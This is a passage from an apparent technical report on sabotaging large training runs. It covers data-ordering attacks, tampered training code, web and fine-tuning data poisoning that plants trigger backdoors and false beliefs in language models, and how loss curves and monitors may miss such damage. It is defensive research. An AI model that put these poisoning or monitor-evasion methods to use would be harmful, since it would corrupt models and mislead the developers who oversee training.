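### Changing only the order of the data

An attacker could also change the order in which training examples arrive without altering the model code or the data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) introduced this attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. They assume the attacker controls something between the stored data and the model, such as the disk, the file system or the program that picks examples at random. In a large company, different teams or suppliers may run these parts.

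Order matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ from two batches, the weights after two steps are approximately

$$w_3 \approx w_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1 ,$$

where $H_2$ describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Swapping the batches leaves the middle term alone and turns the last one into $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. If the batches are alike, this makes almost no difference. The attacker therefore arranges the examples to make the batches as unlike each other as possible, guided by a small model of his own that he trains on the same data.

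Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack on two image classifiers and a small classifier of news articles. When they changed only the order of whole batches, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by 22 to 24 points on CIFAR-100, although they write that the damage was no more than 15%. The news classifier lost at most half a point. When they also moved examples between batches, the image classifiers did no better than random guessing, and the news classifier's best accuracy fell from 91% to between 57% and 89%, depending on the ordering.

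These results probably don't carry over to a large language model. The attacker needs one complete pass through the data to rank the examples before the attack starts, and Poolside trained its smaller model for little more than one pass through its pool of text. An attacker might rank the data beforehand with a second model, but doing that for trillions of tokens would take a lot of computing.

The damage to the image classifiers also came partly from memorisation. After batch reordering on CIFAR-10, the model classified more than 99% of its training images correctly, compared with 95.5% in a clean run, but did much worse on new images. A language model that sees most of its text only once has less chance to memorise it. It would also have to keep learning from batches sorted by difficulty, which would probably make the training loss swing visibly.

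Shumailov and colleagues point out that developers rarely test whether their random sampling is really random. Such a test need not take much work. In Argonne's setup, the same random seed and data files always produce the same batch, so a separate program could work out which examples belong in a given step and compare them with those the model received. This would catch any reordering unless the attacker also controlled the separate program or could alter the seed.

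### What signatures and code review can catch

Companies can already check where their software came from. A digital signature shows that a package came from its publisher and that nobody has changed it since. A reproducible build lets outsiders compile the published source code and confirm that they get exactly the same file. Together, these checks make it hard to swap a genuine package for a tampered one, but attackers have still placed malicious code in packages that developers trusted, including the compression tool XZ Utils and LiteLLM, a library that AI developers use.

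Neither code signing nor reproducible builds examine what a program does to the numbers in a training run. If a trusted engineer adds harmful code to the source, the company's own systems will sign it and build it reproducibly. Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on their add-on, and none reported it as malicious. Public scanning rules don't yet cover software that attacks a model's training. A monitor that looked at summary statistics for each layer and at running times did no better than chance.

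Code review is more promising against the kind of sabotage that Rahaman and colleagues tested, because that sabotage requires code that explicitly changes the gradients after they are calculated and before the weights are updated. Few parts of a training program legitimately need to do this, so a company could require senior approval for any code change at that point. Reviewing compilers and kernels is much harder because they rewrite the calculation for speed, and useful add-ons perform many of the same operations as harmful ones. There is also no standard form to compare an optimised program with.

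For code that has already passed review, Rahaman and colleagues propose limiting which numbers each add-on can read and change, and repeating a sample of training steps on independent software. They implemented neither measure, and they warn that any comparison of the repeated steps with the originals must allow for harmless rounding differences without also allowing an attack.

### What carries over to a large run

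An attacker could realistically get the access these attacks need at a large developer. Outside code arrives almost daily, stolen credentials can be enough to change a repository, and ByteDance accused an intern of altering code to attack his own team's jobs. Faults were hard to diagnose at OpenAI and ByteDance even with expert staff watching the runs. OpenAI's engineers said that signs of trouble turned out to be harmless about half the time. They also thought a run was very unlikely to start without bugs, so a saboteur's fault would be one of many.

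Nobody has shown what a 1.4-point drop on an image classifier would correspond to in a language model's loss or abilities. Engineers on a large training run also monitor many more signals than Rahaman and colleagues tested their attack against. If a few corrupted rows could set off ByteDance's alert, an attack on every gradient might too, depending on how large the changes were.

Forecasts from smaller runs may not expose the damage if those runs used the same tampered library. The library may have made the small models worse too, in which case the forecast would be too pessimistic and the damaged large run might match it. Forecasts are more useful when the tampering affects only the large run, because the result should then fall short of the forecast.

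A developer can get a better check by repeating a few steps on different software. Zhou and colleagues found that with modest care they could match two runs bit for bit, even when the code was several versions apart or one run used another framework. A developer that saved the weights and optimizer state before and after a step could recompute the step from the same batch and compare the results. The two versions would need to share as little code as possible, because a tampered kernel used by both would produce the same error in both. Zhou and colleagues developed the method for accidental faults and did not test it against deliberate tampering.

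## Can poisoned web data lower a model's general ability?

Poisoned web data probably can't lower a model's general ability by much. Anyone can publish text that a language model may later train on, and a few hundred bad documents can teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Making a model worse at everything would take billions of bad tokens that also get past the developer's filters, and there appears to be no public case of a large language model losing general ability this way. The danger is greater for subjects that the web covers thinly and for the small datasets that developers use after pre-training.

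### How a web page gets into a training set

Most pre-training text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Software then extracts the text from each page, identifies its language, removes duplicates and discards pages that score badly for quality. The developer mixes the remaining text with other sources, such as code, and decides how heavily to sample each.

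Getting a website crawled is easy. *Feeding the Crawlers* (2026), slides from an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) meeting, describes an experiment with an invented company's website, which contained large amounts of simply arranged text. In five months the site served a billion requests for 969 million different page addresses, and five crawlers made more than three quarters of the requests. Even at 1,000 tokens a page, that would be almost a trillion tokens, although no single crawler collected all of it. The experiment doesn't show that any of this text ended up in a model's training data.

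*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could reliably get poisoned data into a particular dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who downloads the images gets whatever those addresses now contain. Some of the domain names had expired and were for sale. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public datasets. The researchers bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this to two of the datasets and found none.

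Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. Developers train on periodic copies of it, so a malicious edit can survive in a copy even if volunteers soon remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably have lowered the figure.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used this estimate to argue that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the training data of OLMo, an open language model, through Wikipedia alone. Their figure assumes that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of that data, which looks far too high. The dataset has about three trillion tokens and English Wikipedia has roughly five billion words, so Wikipedia would have to appear about 20 times to make up 4.3%. If it appeared once, the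 attacker could poison only about 0.014% of the data.

Publishers can defend against both attacks. A dataset's publisher can list a hash of every image so that downloaders can reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted this defense, but it also rejects good data. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply its editors' corrections before releasing it, which Carlini and colleagues estimate would cut vandalism by a factor of five. Neither defense works for an ordinary web crawl, because nobody has a trusted original of an arbitrary page.

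### What 250 documents can do

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document taught the model to produce random tokens after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

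This was a backdoor rather than a loss of ability, and the researchers measured success by comparing the text each model produced with and without the trigger.

They tested general ability on a different model with a different backdoor. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on five batches of poisoned text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on 995 batches of clean text and tested it on eight benchmarks. Its scores differed from the clean model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, which they judged insignificant. Further clean training also slowly weakened the backdoor.

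Zhang and colleagues used far more poison, replacing 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens on which they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models into chat assistants. A trigger for gibberish and a trigger that made the model repeat its private instructions still worked after fine-tuning, but one for bypassing safety training did not. The gibberish trigger worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones.

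Their fourth attack needed no trigger. It taught the models to prefer one product to another or to get a factual comparison wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California. Any user who asked that question could get the wrong answer, so this attack comes closer to degradation. But it covered only 100 comparisons. If the poisoned text was evenly divided, each comparison used about a million tokens, though Zhang and colleagues did not test how few would have been enough.

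*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, did the same for one subject. The researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 false articles they generated for $5. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to a passage from the researchers in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The poisoned models matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the damage. The researchers found that comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, was a better check.

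### Why the damage stays narrow

A language model learns what tends to follow a given piece of text. The effect of poison on a prompt therefore depends mostly on how much of the relevant training text is poisoned. If $n_p$ poisoned tokens and $n_c$ clean tokens bear on the prompt, the poisoned share is

$$r = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}.$$

The share can be very different for different prompts:

| What the prompt is about | Poisoned tokens | Relevant clean tokens | Poisoned share |
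|---|---|---|---|
| An invented trigger phrase | 420,000 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| A narrow subject | 1 million | 10 million (assumed) | 9% |
| Anything at all | 15 billion | About 15 trillion | 0.1% |

This would explain why the number of poisoned documents Souly and colleagues needed did not grow with the dataset, since almost none of the added clean text contains the trigger.

The last row, for general ability, applies Zhang and colleagues' 0.1% to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The attacker would need 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Writing them would cost about $75,000 at the price the medical researchers paid. A state or a wealthy company could easily afford that, so the harder problem is getting so much text into the corpus.

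Even then, the model would probably lose very little ability. If the poison were merely useless, the developer would waste 0.1% of its training, which is 78 minutes of a 54-day run. To waste 5%, the attacker would need 750 billion poisoned tokens, a quarter the size of OLMo's dataset.

Misleading text could in principle do more harm than useless text, but there is a limit for a model that learns its data perfectly. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the documents is poisoned, and a clean document $x$ has probability $P(x)$ among the clean documents and $Q(x)$ among the poisoned ones. The model would give $x$ the probability

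$$(1-p)\,P(x) + p\,Q(x) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,P(x).$$

Its loss on $x$, summed over all tokens, is therefore at most $-\ln(1-p)$ higher than that of a perfect model of the clean text. For $p = 0.1\%$, this bound is 0.001 for the whole document. In Altenbernd's experiments with hardware errors, a loss increase of 0.1 per token corresponded to 30 to 40% of a short run.

Real models are imperfect learners with limited capacity. Poison that takes up some of that capacity, or that interferes with learning early in training, could do more harm than this calculation allows. No published experiment has measured how much more at the scale of a large language model. The available evidence is reassuring. Research cited by Carlini and colleagues shows that large networks tolerate a great deal of random error in their training labels.

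### Where dilution gives less protection

The calculation assumes that poisoned text competes with the whole dataset. A specialised subject, such as an unusual programming language or a small branch of engineering, may have only a few million tokens of good text. An attacker could outweigh that text with a modest number of documents. The model would be worse at that subject but normal elsewhere, so its score on a general benchmark would barely change.

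Fine-tuning sets are also small. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples and found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the clean set. Lowering general quality should depend more on the share of examples that are poisoned, but a large share is easy to reach in a small set. For example, 500 poisoned examples make up 5% of a set of 10,000.

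An attacker would usually need inside access to poison fine-tuning data, or a job with an outside contractor that writes the examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often check this data by hand. A developer can also repeat fine-tuning without a suspect batch and compare the results, for a small fraction of the cost of pre-training.

The published fine-tuning attacks have aimed at hidden or narrow harm, and the models' general benchmark scores have usually changed little. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o also kept similar scores on general medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data.

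In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is trained to favor those that earn higher rewards. One common method calculates the reward with a second model, called a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Souly and colleagues cite work in which researchers planted a backdoor by corrupting those choices. If the reward model learned a general mistake, such as scoring confident wrong answers too highly, it would apply that mistake to every answer it scored.

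Dilution would offer little protection here because a single corrupted reward can influence thousands of training examples. Similarly, a coding task with a faulty test would reward the wrong solution each time the model attempted the task. An outsider might be able to exploit this if a developer built its tasks from public code repositories. These concerns are largely untested, since published work on corrupted rewards has mainly studied backdoors, not loss of ability.

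### Poisoning a dataset from inside

Some researchers have tried to lower a model's general performance, mostly with image classifiers. In *Trainwreck*, Zahálka (2023) assumes an attacker breaks into a developer's storage, copies the training images, alters them and puts them back. The alterations make images from similar categories harder to tell apart, but change no colour value by more than about 3% of its range. The number of images in each category stays the same.

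Zahálka tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, with three types of classifier. It was at least about as damaging as earlier poisoning attacks, and one poisoned dataset harmed all three. The attacker can also choose how much damage to do by changing how many images to poison. Zahálka measures an attack's total harm as

$$C = \Delta \times t,$$

where $\Delta$ is the lost accuracy and $t$ is how long the attack lasts before somebody stops it. A larger $\Delta$ tends to shorten $t$. He argues that the most useful result for a saboteur is a model too weak to deploy but good enough that its developers blame their own mistakes.

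This is almost exactly what this report means by covert degradation, but it is hard to transfer to web text. Every pixel of an image can change slightly without a person noticing, while changing a sentence means replacing whole tokens. The attacker also had access to the complete dataset, which no outsider has. A developer can detect such tampering by storing hashes of its files separately and checking the files against them before training. However, hashes reveal only changes made after the data was collected, so they do not show whether a page was already bad when it arrived.

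| Study | Access needed | Largest test | Effect | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Control of expired web addresses | Image-text model trained on about 400 million pairs | A chosen image misclassified in 60% of attempts, with 1,000 poisoned images | Hashes of the original images |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents in the pre-training data | 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | Filters for unnatural text, or tests that happen to include the trigger |
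| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of the pre-training data | 7 billion parameters | Triggered behaviour and false comparisons | Filters for some attacks, direct questions about the false comparisons |
| *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* | 0.001% of the pre-training data | 100 billion training tokens | 4.8% more harmful content | Comparison with established medical facts |
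| Zahálka | The developer's stored dataset | Fine-tuned image classifier | General loss of accuracy | Hashes kept elsewhere |

Only Zahálka's attack lowered performance across the board, and it needed the most access.

### What filters remove

Filtering changes the arithmetic because it can remove poisoned and clean text at different rates. If a fraction $s_p$ of the poisoned tokens and $s_c$ of the clean tokens survive, the poisoned share falls from $p$ to

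$$p' = \frac{p\,s_p}{p\,s_p + (1-p)\,s_c}.$$

Poolside used a quality score to discard 25.8% of its web samples. If a similar filter kept 74.2% of clean text but only a tenth of the poison, the poison's share of the data would fall from 0.1% to about 0.013%. If the poison scored higher than the average web page, the filter would raise its share instead.

An attacker who wants general damage therefore has to trade damage against the risk of detection. Random tokens would teach a model nothing useful, but they are easy to recognise, and Zhang and colleagues expect that filters which measure how predictable a text is may catch them. Fluent, well-organised text is more likely to get through, but most of what a model learns from it is correct. For example, an article with false claims about vaccines still has ordinary grammar and sensible paragraphs, and it probably gets most other facts right.

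Deduplication stops an attacker from publishing the same page a million times, but it is less of an obstacle now that language models can cheaply write a million different pages. The weight a developer gives each source can help or hinder an attacker. If a developer samples little from unfamiliar websites, a large poisoned site has little effect. But developers often train on Wikipedia more than once because they trust it, which would also repeat any bad edits it contained.

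Zhang and colleagues inserted their poison directly into the training data without running it through a developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) criticises earlier work for skipping this step and models whether planted text would survive extraction and quality filtering. It finds that poison can still affect training when it reads more like natural text and lacks the markers of a chat conversation. That comparison used a poisoned share of 0.1% and three pairs of entities, so it concerns a model's preferences, not its general ability.

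Developers can also test a source by training small models with and without it, which would reveal text that clearly lowered performance. This test would be much less useful if the poison were spread thinly over many sites, because small models trained on the same corpus would all be damaged.

### Poison Fountain and similar campaigns

Several groups now deliberately publish bad text for AI crawlers. The best known, Poison Fountain, started around the beginning of 2026 and asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to poisoned material. Futurism reports that the group's members work for major US AI companies, but the claim is hard to check because it comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Register.

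The Poison Fountain campaign seems to have begun with a misreading. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes The Register, which attributes the idea to an October 2025 Anthropic paper and explains that "only a few malicious documents are required to degrade model quality". The paper is evidently the one by Souly and colleagues, which showed only that a few documents can plant a trigger. Without a shared trigger, Poison Fountain would need an enormous volume of poisoned data to do what its supporters hope.

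Other projects have a more modest aim. Iocaine is a free program that feeds nonsense to crawlers. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, writes that it is meant to make scraping uneconomic, because crawlers place heavy loads on small websites. It could do this without damaging any model if companies had to spend money collecting the nonsense and filtering it out.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody had previously measured the output of deployed text and code tools. It traces the output of three of them through crawling and filtering as far as a pre-training corpus, but does not measure the effect on a trained model. Bad code on an ordinary web page would not reach a model built like StarCoder2, an open programming model trained on files from code repositories. Somebody would have to upload the code to a repository, which at least one tool already does automatically.

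The closest thing to a real case involves DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained on those repositories, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and an outsider would find it hard to prove which documents a company had used. Even if the account is entirely right, the planted text let users bypass the safety rules but did not make the model less capable.

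## Would the loss curve show the damage?

The loss curve would probably show a sudden, severe fault within minutes. The curve is much less useful for detecting damage that is slight, gradual or present from the first step. To detect that kind of damage, a developer has to know what the loss would have been in a healthy run, and it is unclear whether anyone can forecast this accurately enough for the largest models.

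### What engineers watch

Engineers watch the loss most closely, but it is noisy, because some batches of text are harder to predict than others. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, explains how its makers allowed for this. Their software took the median loss $m_t$ over a trailing window $W(t)$ of about 1% of the run, then measured how far the individual losses $y_s$ typically lay from the median:

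$$d_t = \operatorname{median}_{s \in W(t)} |y_s - m_s| .$$

A loss counts as a spike if it exceeds the median by many times $d_t$. This definition keeps working as training proceeds because the median and $d_t$ both adjust to the falling curve.

The gradient norm has no fixed healthy value either. In the K2-V2 run it rose until about halfway through training and then fell, whereas in other runs it usually rises towards the end. A sudden jump is therefore more informative than a slow change.

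Engineers can also track activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the text. Altenbernd recommends watching the largest attention score, which helps determine how much one token influences another. This score normally changes smoothly from step to step. In one of the five forward calculations he tested, errors raised it to between 3,000 and $3 \times 10^{20}$, an increase that even an unusually large update to the weights could not have caused.

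Invalid values, such as NaN or infinity, are the clearest sign of an error, but most of ByteDance's silent errors never produced one. A drop in throughput occasionally reveals a fault. One of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined took 50 times as long as normal to do 64-bit matrix multiplications and got all of them wrong. The faulty GPUs' temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

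### A sudden fault on 10,000 GPUs

Lei and colleagues published the curves from one incident in a ByteDance run on around 10,000 GPUs. The loss, the gradient norm and the perplexity of individual sentences all spiked within a stretch of about 40 steps. The loss changed least of the three, with plotted values that differ by only about 4%, while the gradient norm varies several-fold. Engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

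Zheng and colleagues injected errors into training and measured how often such signals appeared. The loss revealed 16% of the errors, after 127 steps on average, and the gradient norm revealed 17%, after 109. If a run of a million steps takes 54 days, 127 steps take about ten minutes, so a rollback would lose very little work. An older method, which checks whether the optimizer's running averages exceed calculated limits, revealed 33% after 25 steps.

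Some of the missed errors were presumably harmless, so the loss may catch harmful errors more often than 16% suggests. On real hardware, though, the loss and gradient norm together revealed only 25% of the confirmed defective GPUs, and neither could show which GPU was at fault.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the numbers in the calculation by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from an unaltered run's by less than 0.1, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

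### Spikes with innocent causes

Healthy runs have spikes too. The K2-V2 run had a severe one around step 464,000, which its monitoring software detected immediately. *SPAM* (2025) reports irregular jumps in the gradient, with matching bumps in the loss, in ordinary training of models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. According to *ZClip* (2025), a paper on limiting such jumps, one team spent an extra 30 days dealing with loss spikes while training a 65-billion-parameter model.

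Researchers disagree about whether these spikes do harm. *SPAM* concludes that they do. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model trained on text and biological data, reports no lasting damage. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had about the same loss on held-out text and data. The spikes' duration may explain the disagreement. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing.

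That model's engineers programmed the training software to skip any update that caused a spike and to mix the affected text back into later batches. If the spike persisted, the software lowered the learning rate. This limits the damage whatever the cause, but it can also make an investigation less likely, because occasional spikes caused by a hardware fault or tampered code would appear in the log as routine skips.

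Repeating a training step doesn't always reveal why the loss spiked. ByteDance's engineers suspected hardware when spikes appeared at different steps in runs from the same checkpoint. *ZClip* reports that engineers training PaLM, an earlier Google model, also could not reliably reproduce a spike by replaying the batch that triggered it. The PaLM engineers blamed rare combinations of a particular batch and optimizer state. Irregular spikes are therefore good evidence of a hardware fault only if the replay restores everything exactly, including the optimizer's state and the order in which GPUs add numbers.

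### Flagging a harmful update

Altenbernd's detector watches the size of the updates to the weights. For each group of weights, the software calculates the root mean square of the updates, and it keeps the largest result, $R_t$. In a healthy run, $R_t$ changes little between one step and the next. The software compares

$$\Delta R_t = |R_t - R_{t-1}|$$

with the average change during the early part of training. It flags a step when the change is far above that average, and it is more sensitive when the gradient norm has jumped as well. It then repeats the step with the same weights and batch, and a different answer points to a hardware error.

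He tried the detector on the three models from his error experiments:

| Model (parameters) | Loss, clean | Loss with errors | Loss with errors and repeated steps | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.0% |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.6% |

Repeating the flagged steps removed essentially all the damage, and the detector raised no false alarms in the clean runs. However, Altenbernd injected only the error types that had done the most damage in his earlier tests, and he switched the errors off while the software repeated a step. He also did not test the detector on a run spread over several GPUs.

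Xia and colleagues got weaker results when they tested the same method on other errors. When each error affected only ten numbers, the method reduced the lasting damage to their 1-billion-parameter model from 0.017 to 0.011. It left less damage when each error affected 100,000 numbers, keeping the final loss within about 0.005 of normal, even though these errors made the unprotected model diverge. A simple alarm for loss spikes did almost nothing about the small errors in that model.

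The method also slowed Xia and colleagues' training by 11 to 12%, compared with Altenbernd's 1%. This may be partly because calculating $R_t$ takes a similar amount of work however much text a GPU processes in a step.

Xia and colleagues built an activation monitor that compares each replica with the median of the others. Within the part of the calculation it covers, it detected 35% of the ten-number errors in one model and 15% in the other. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. A single alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate a million-step run would have about 600 false alarms, compared with perhaps seven genuine hardware incidents on 10,000 GPUs. Software could repeat those 600 steps with little compute, but engineers could not investigate that many alarms.

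As with any replay on the same software, none of these repeats would expose tampered code or poisoned data.

### How long a small shift takes to show

Suppose the loss varies randomly between steps with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a fault suddenly raises its average by 0.001. An engineer compares the average of $n$ steps before the fault with the average of $n$ steps after it. The standard error of the difference is $0.02\sqrt{2/n}$. For a shift of size $\delta$ to equal three standard errors, each window needs

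$$n = 18\left(\frac{0.02}{\delta}\right)^2$$

steps, which is 7,200 for a shift of 0.001. In a run of a million steps over 54 days, the times are:

| Shift in loss | Steps in each window | Time after the fault begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Seconds |
| 0.01 | 72 | 6 minutes |
| 0.001 | 7,200 | 9 hours |
| 0.0001 | 720,000 | 39 days |

Two windows of 720,000 steps don't fit into the run. The real times would be longer, because the calculation assumes the noise in one step is unrelated to the noise in the next. It also assumes the engineer knows when the fault began. An engineer who tried many possible starting points would find some large differences by chance and would need a stricter test.

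A spike detector like K2-V2's would not flag such a shift, because the shift is a twentieth of the ordinary noise. The trailing median also rises to the new level once most of its window comes from after the fault.

### The loss is falling anyway

The calculation also assumes that the loss would otherwise have stayed level. If it were instead falling by 0.1 per million steps late in the run, the average would drop by 0.00072 between neighbouring windows of 7,200 steps without any fault. A fault that added 0.001 would produce a net rise of 0.00028, which is less than one standard error. If the fault developed gradually, the curve would only fall a little more slowly, and engineers expect it to flatten late in training.

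An engineer can fit a line to the earlier losses and subtract it, but this works only while the trend continues, and developers change the trend themselves when they alter the learning rate or the data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes training the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, in two phases with different mixes of data. A change in the loss when the second phase began could come from the new mix, and the curve alone can't show whether something else changed too.

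At the same assumed slope, a rise of 0.001 in the loss would set the run back 10,000 steps, or 1% of its length. A setback of 5%, which few attackers would think worth much risk, would raise the curve by 0.005. If that happened suddenly and the underlying trend was known, 288 steps on each side would be enough to see it, which is about 20 minutes of training. The difficulty in detecting serious damage is therefore knowing where the curve should be, rather than separating the damage from random noise.

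### What the curve could be compared with

Comparing the loss curve with one from a complete reference run would be a good way to detect the damage. Altenbernd repeated his clean runs with different random starting weights, and their final losses had a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the damage from his injected errors stood out clearly. At full scale, though, a reference run is usually too expensive.

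Restarting from a checkpoint and repeating a short stretch takes much less compute. Both runs use the same batches, so a difficult batch raises the loss in each and most of the noise cancels. Xia and colleagues did this with two models of under 140 million parameters. After 800 to 950 steps, the final losses of their clean runs differed by less than 0.0005, although the gap reached 0.009 at individual earlier steps. A comparison this precise could reveal the 0.001 shift without two windows of 7,200 steps. But it reveals only damage that occurs after the checkpoint, and only if the cause is absent from the second run.

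Training on large clusters is less repeatable unless engineers take special care. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job with the GPUs connected in different ways, and the loss changed by up to roughly 0.01 within 100 steps because the GPUs added the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Changing the number of GPUs between 64 and 128 moved the loss more than one faulty GPU did. A developer who repeated the work on a smaller cluster to save money could therefore mistake the effect of cluster size for a fault, or miss a real fault because of it.

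Developers can also forecast a large model's loss from smaller models. The K2-Horizon team trained four of their models, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens, and used a published method to scale settings such as the learning rate together. After normalisation, the four loss curves were nearly identical. A developer could train the smaller models first and compare the large model's curve with theirs during training, which could expose a fault confined to the large run.

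In the earlier example, the forecast would have to be accurate to within 0.005, or 0.25% if the loss is about 2, to reveal damage equivalent to losing 5% of training. Curves that are "nearly identical" may not agree that closely. The comparison of four models also left out the most expensive one, with 375 billion parameters, because it trained on fewer tokens and its data changed partway through. The team has published the training logs for all six models, so outsiders can measure how well one size predicts another.

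### Fast, late or never

| Damage | When the loss curve shows it | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A few huge errors | Within minutes | A spike alarm |
| A sudden shift of a few thousandths | Minutes to hours | A known trend |
| A gradual loss of quality | Late, if at all | A reference run or an accurate forecast |
| A model that is worse from the first step | Never on its own | A reference run without the same cause |
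| Weakness in one small subject | Probably never | A separate test of that subject |

The last row follows because the loss is an average. If a subject makes up 0.1% of the text and the model's loss on it doubles from 2 to 4, the overall loss rises by only 0.002. If poisoned text caused the weakness, even that rise might not appear, because the training loss would measure how well the model predicts the poisoned text, which it may learn to do well.

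Poison can also raise the loss without doing much harm. K2-Horizon's larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so their average loss on random tokens would be at least $\ln 250{,}624 \approx 12.4$. If random tokens made up 0.1% of the training text, they would raise an average loss of 2 by about 0.01, even if the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of trusted text that is kept out of training avoids both problems, if the set includes enough text on the affected subject.

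## Does redundant computation catch silent errors, and at what cost?

Redundant computation catches most known silent errors, and the effective system with the lowest overhead slows training by less than 1%. Testing GPUs between jobs is much less reliable, because many faults appear only during a real training run. Doing all the arithmetic twice is the most thorough approach, but even an efficient version slows training by 3 to 14%. Most of these checks work only if healthy hardware gives exactly the same answer every time.

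### Testing GPUs between jobs

Engineers can take a GPU out of service and test it with a chip maker's diagnostic suite or with GPU-Burn, which stresses the chip by multiplying matrices continuously. Lei and colleagues say that finding a single faulty GPU with a diagnostic suite takes more than eight hours.

Zheng and colleagues ran three offline tests on GPUs they knew were defective, and each test missed most of them. GPU-Burn found 20%, the standard hardware diagnostics found 30%, and a program that searches for inputs likely to expose errors found 37.5%.

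The tests miss faults mainly because they use different numbers from a real run. One of the defective GPUs got 32-bit matrix multiplications wrong only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Lei and colleagues found the same pattern on another GPU by scaling the two matrices up and down. A 32-bit multiplier has $2^{64}$ possible pairs of inputs, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. Meta (2025) adds that faults also depend on voltage, clock speed, temperature and age, and considers frequent testing necessary throughout a device's life.

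Rare faults also take a lot of repetition to find. If a calculation goes wrong with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ repeats expose the fault is

$$1 - (1-p)^n,$$

which reaches 95% at about $n = 3/p$. The rarest fault in Zheng and colleagues' sample appeared once in a hundred million repeats, so a test would need about 300 million. At a thousandth of a second each, that takes three and a half days, and it covers only one calculation.

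Estimates of how well diagnostics work vary widely. Lei and colleagues cite a figure of about 70% from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, but when they ran thorough diagnostics on eight machines with known faults, they detected only two. They explain, convincingly, that ByteDance had already used stress tests to remove the obviously bad GPUs, so these eight were the hard cases. The 70% figure is probably a better guide to screening new hardware, while two out of eight is probably closer to what to expect when searching for faults among GPUs that have already passed.

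Diagnostics can also cause problems. At ByteDance, one procedure accidentally removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed, and the next training job ran slowly until engineers found the cause.

Besides scanning idle machines, Google keeps spares ready to replace any that fail. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the matrix unit of Ironwood, a recent generation of Google's own AI chips, has a built-in self-test that runs at the factory, during burn-in and after the chip enters service. The test uses its own patterns, so it can miss a fault that only real training data triggers.

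### Checking a multiplication with sums

Checksum detection tests the real calculation as it happens. Take two small matrices and their product:

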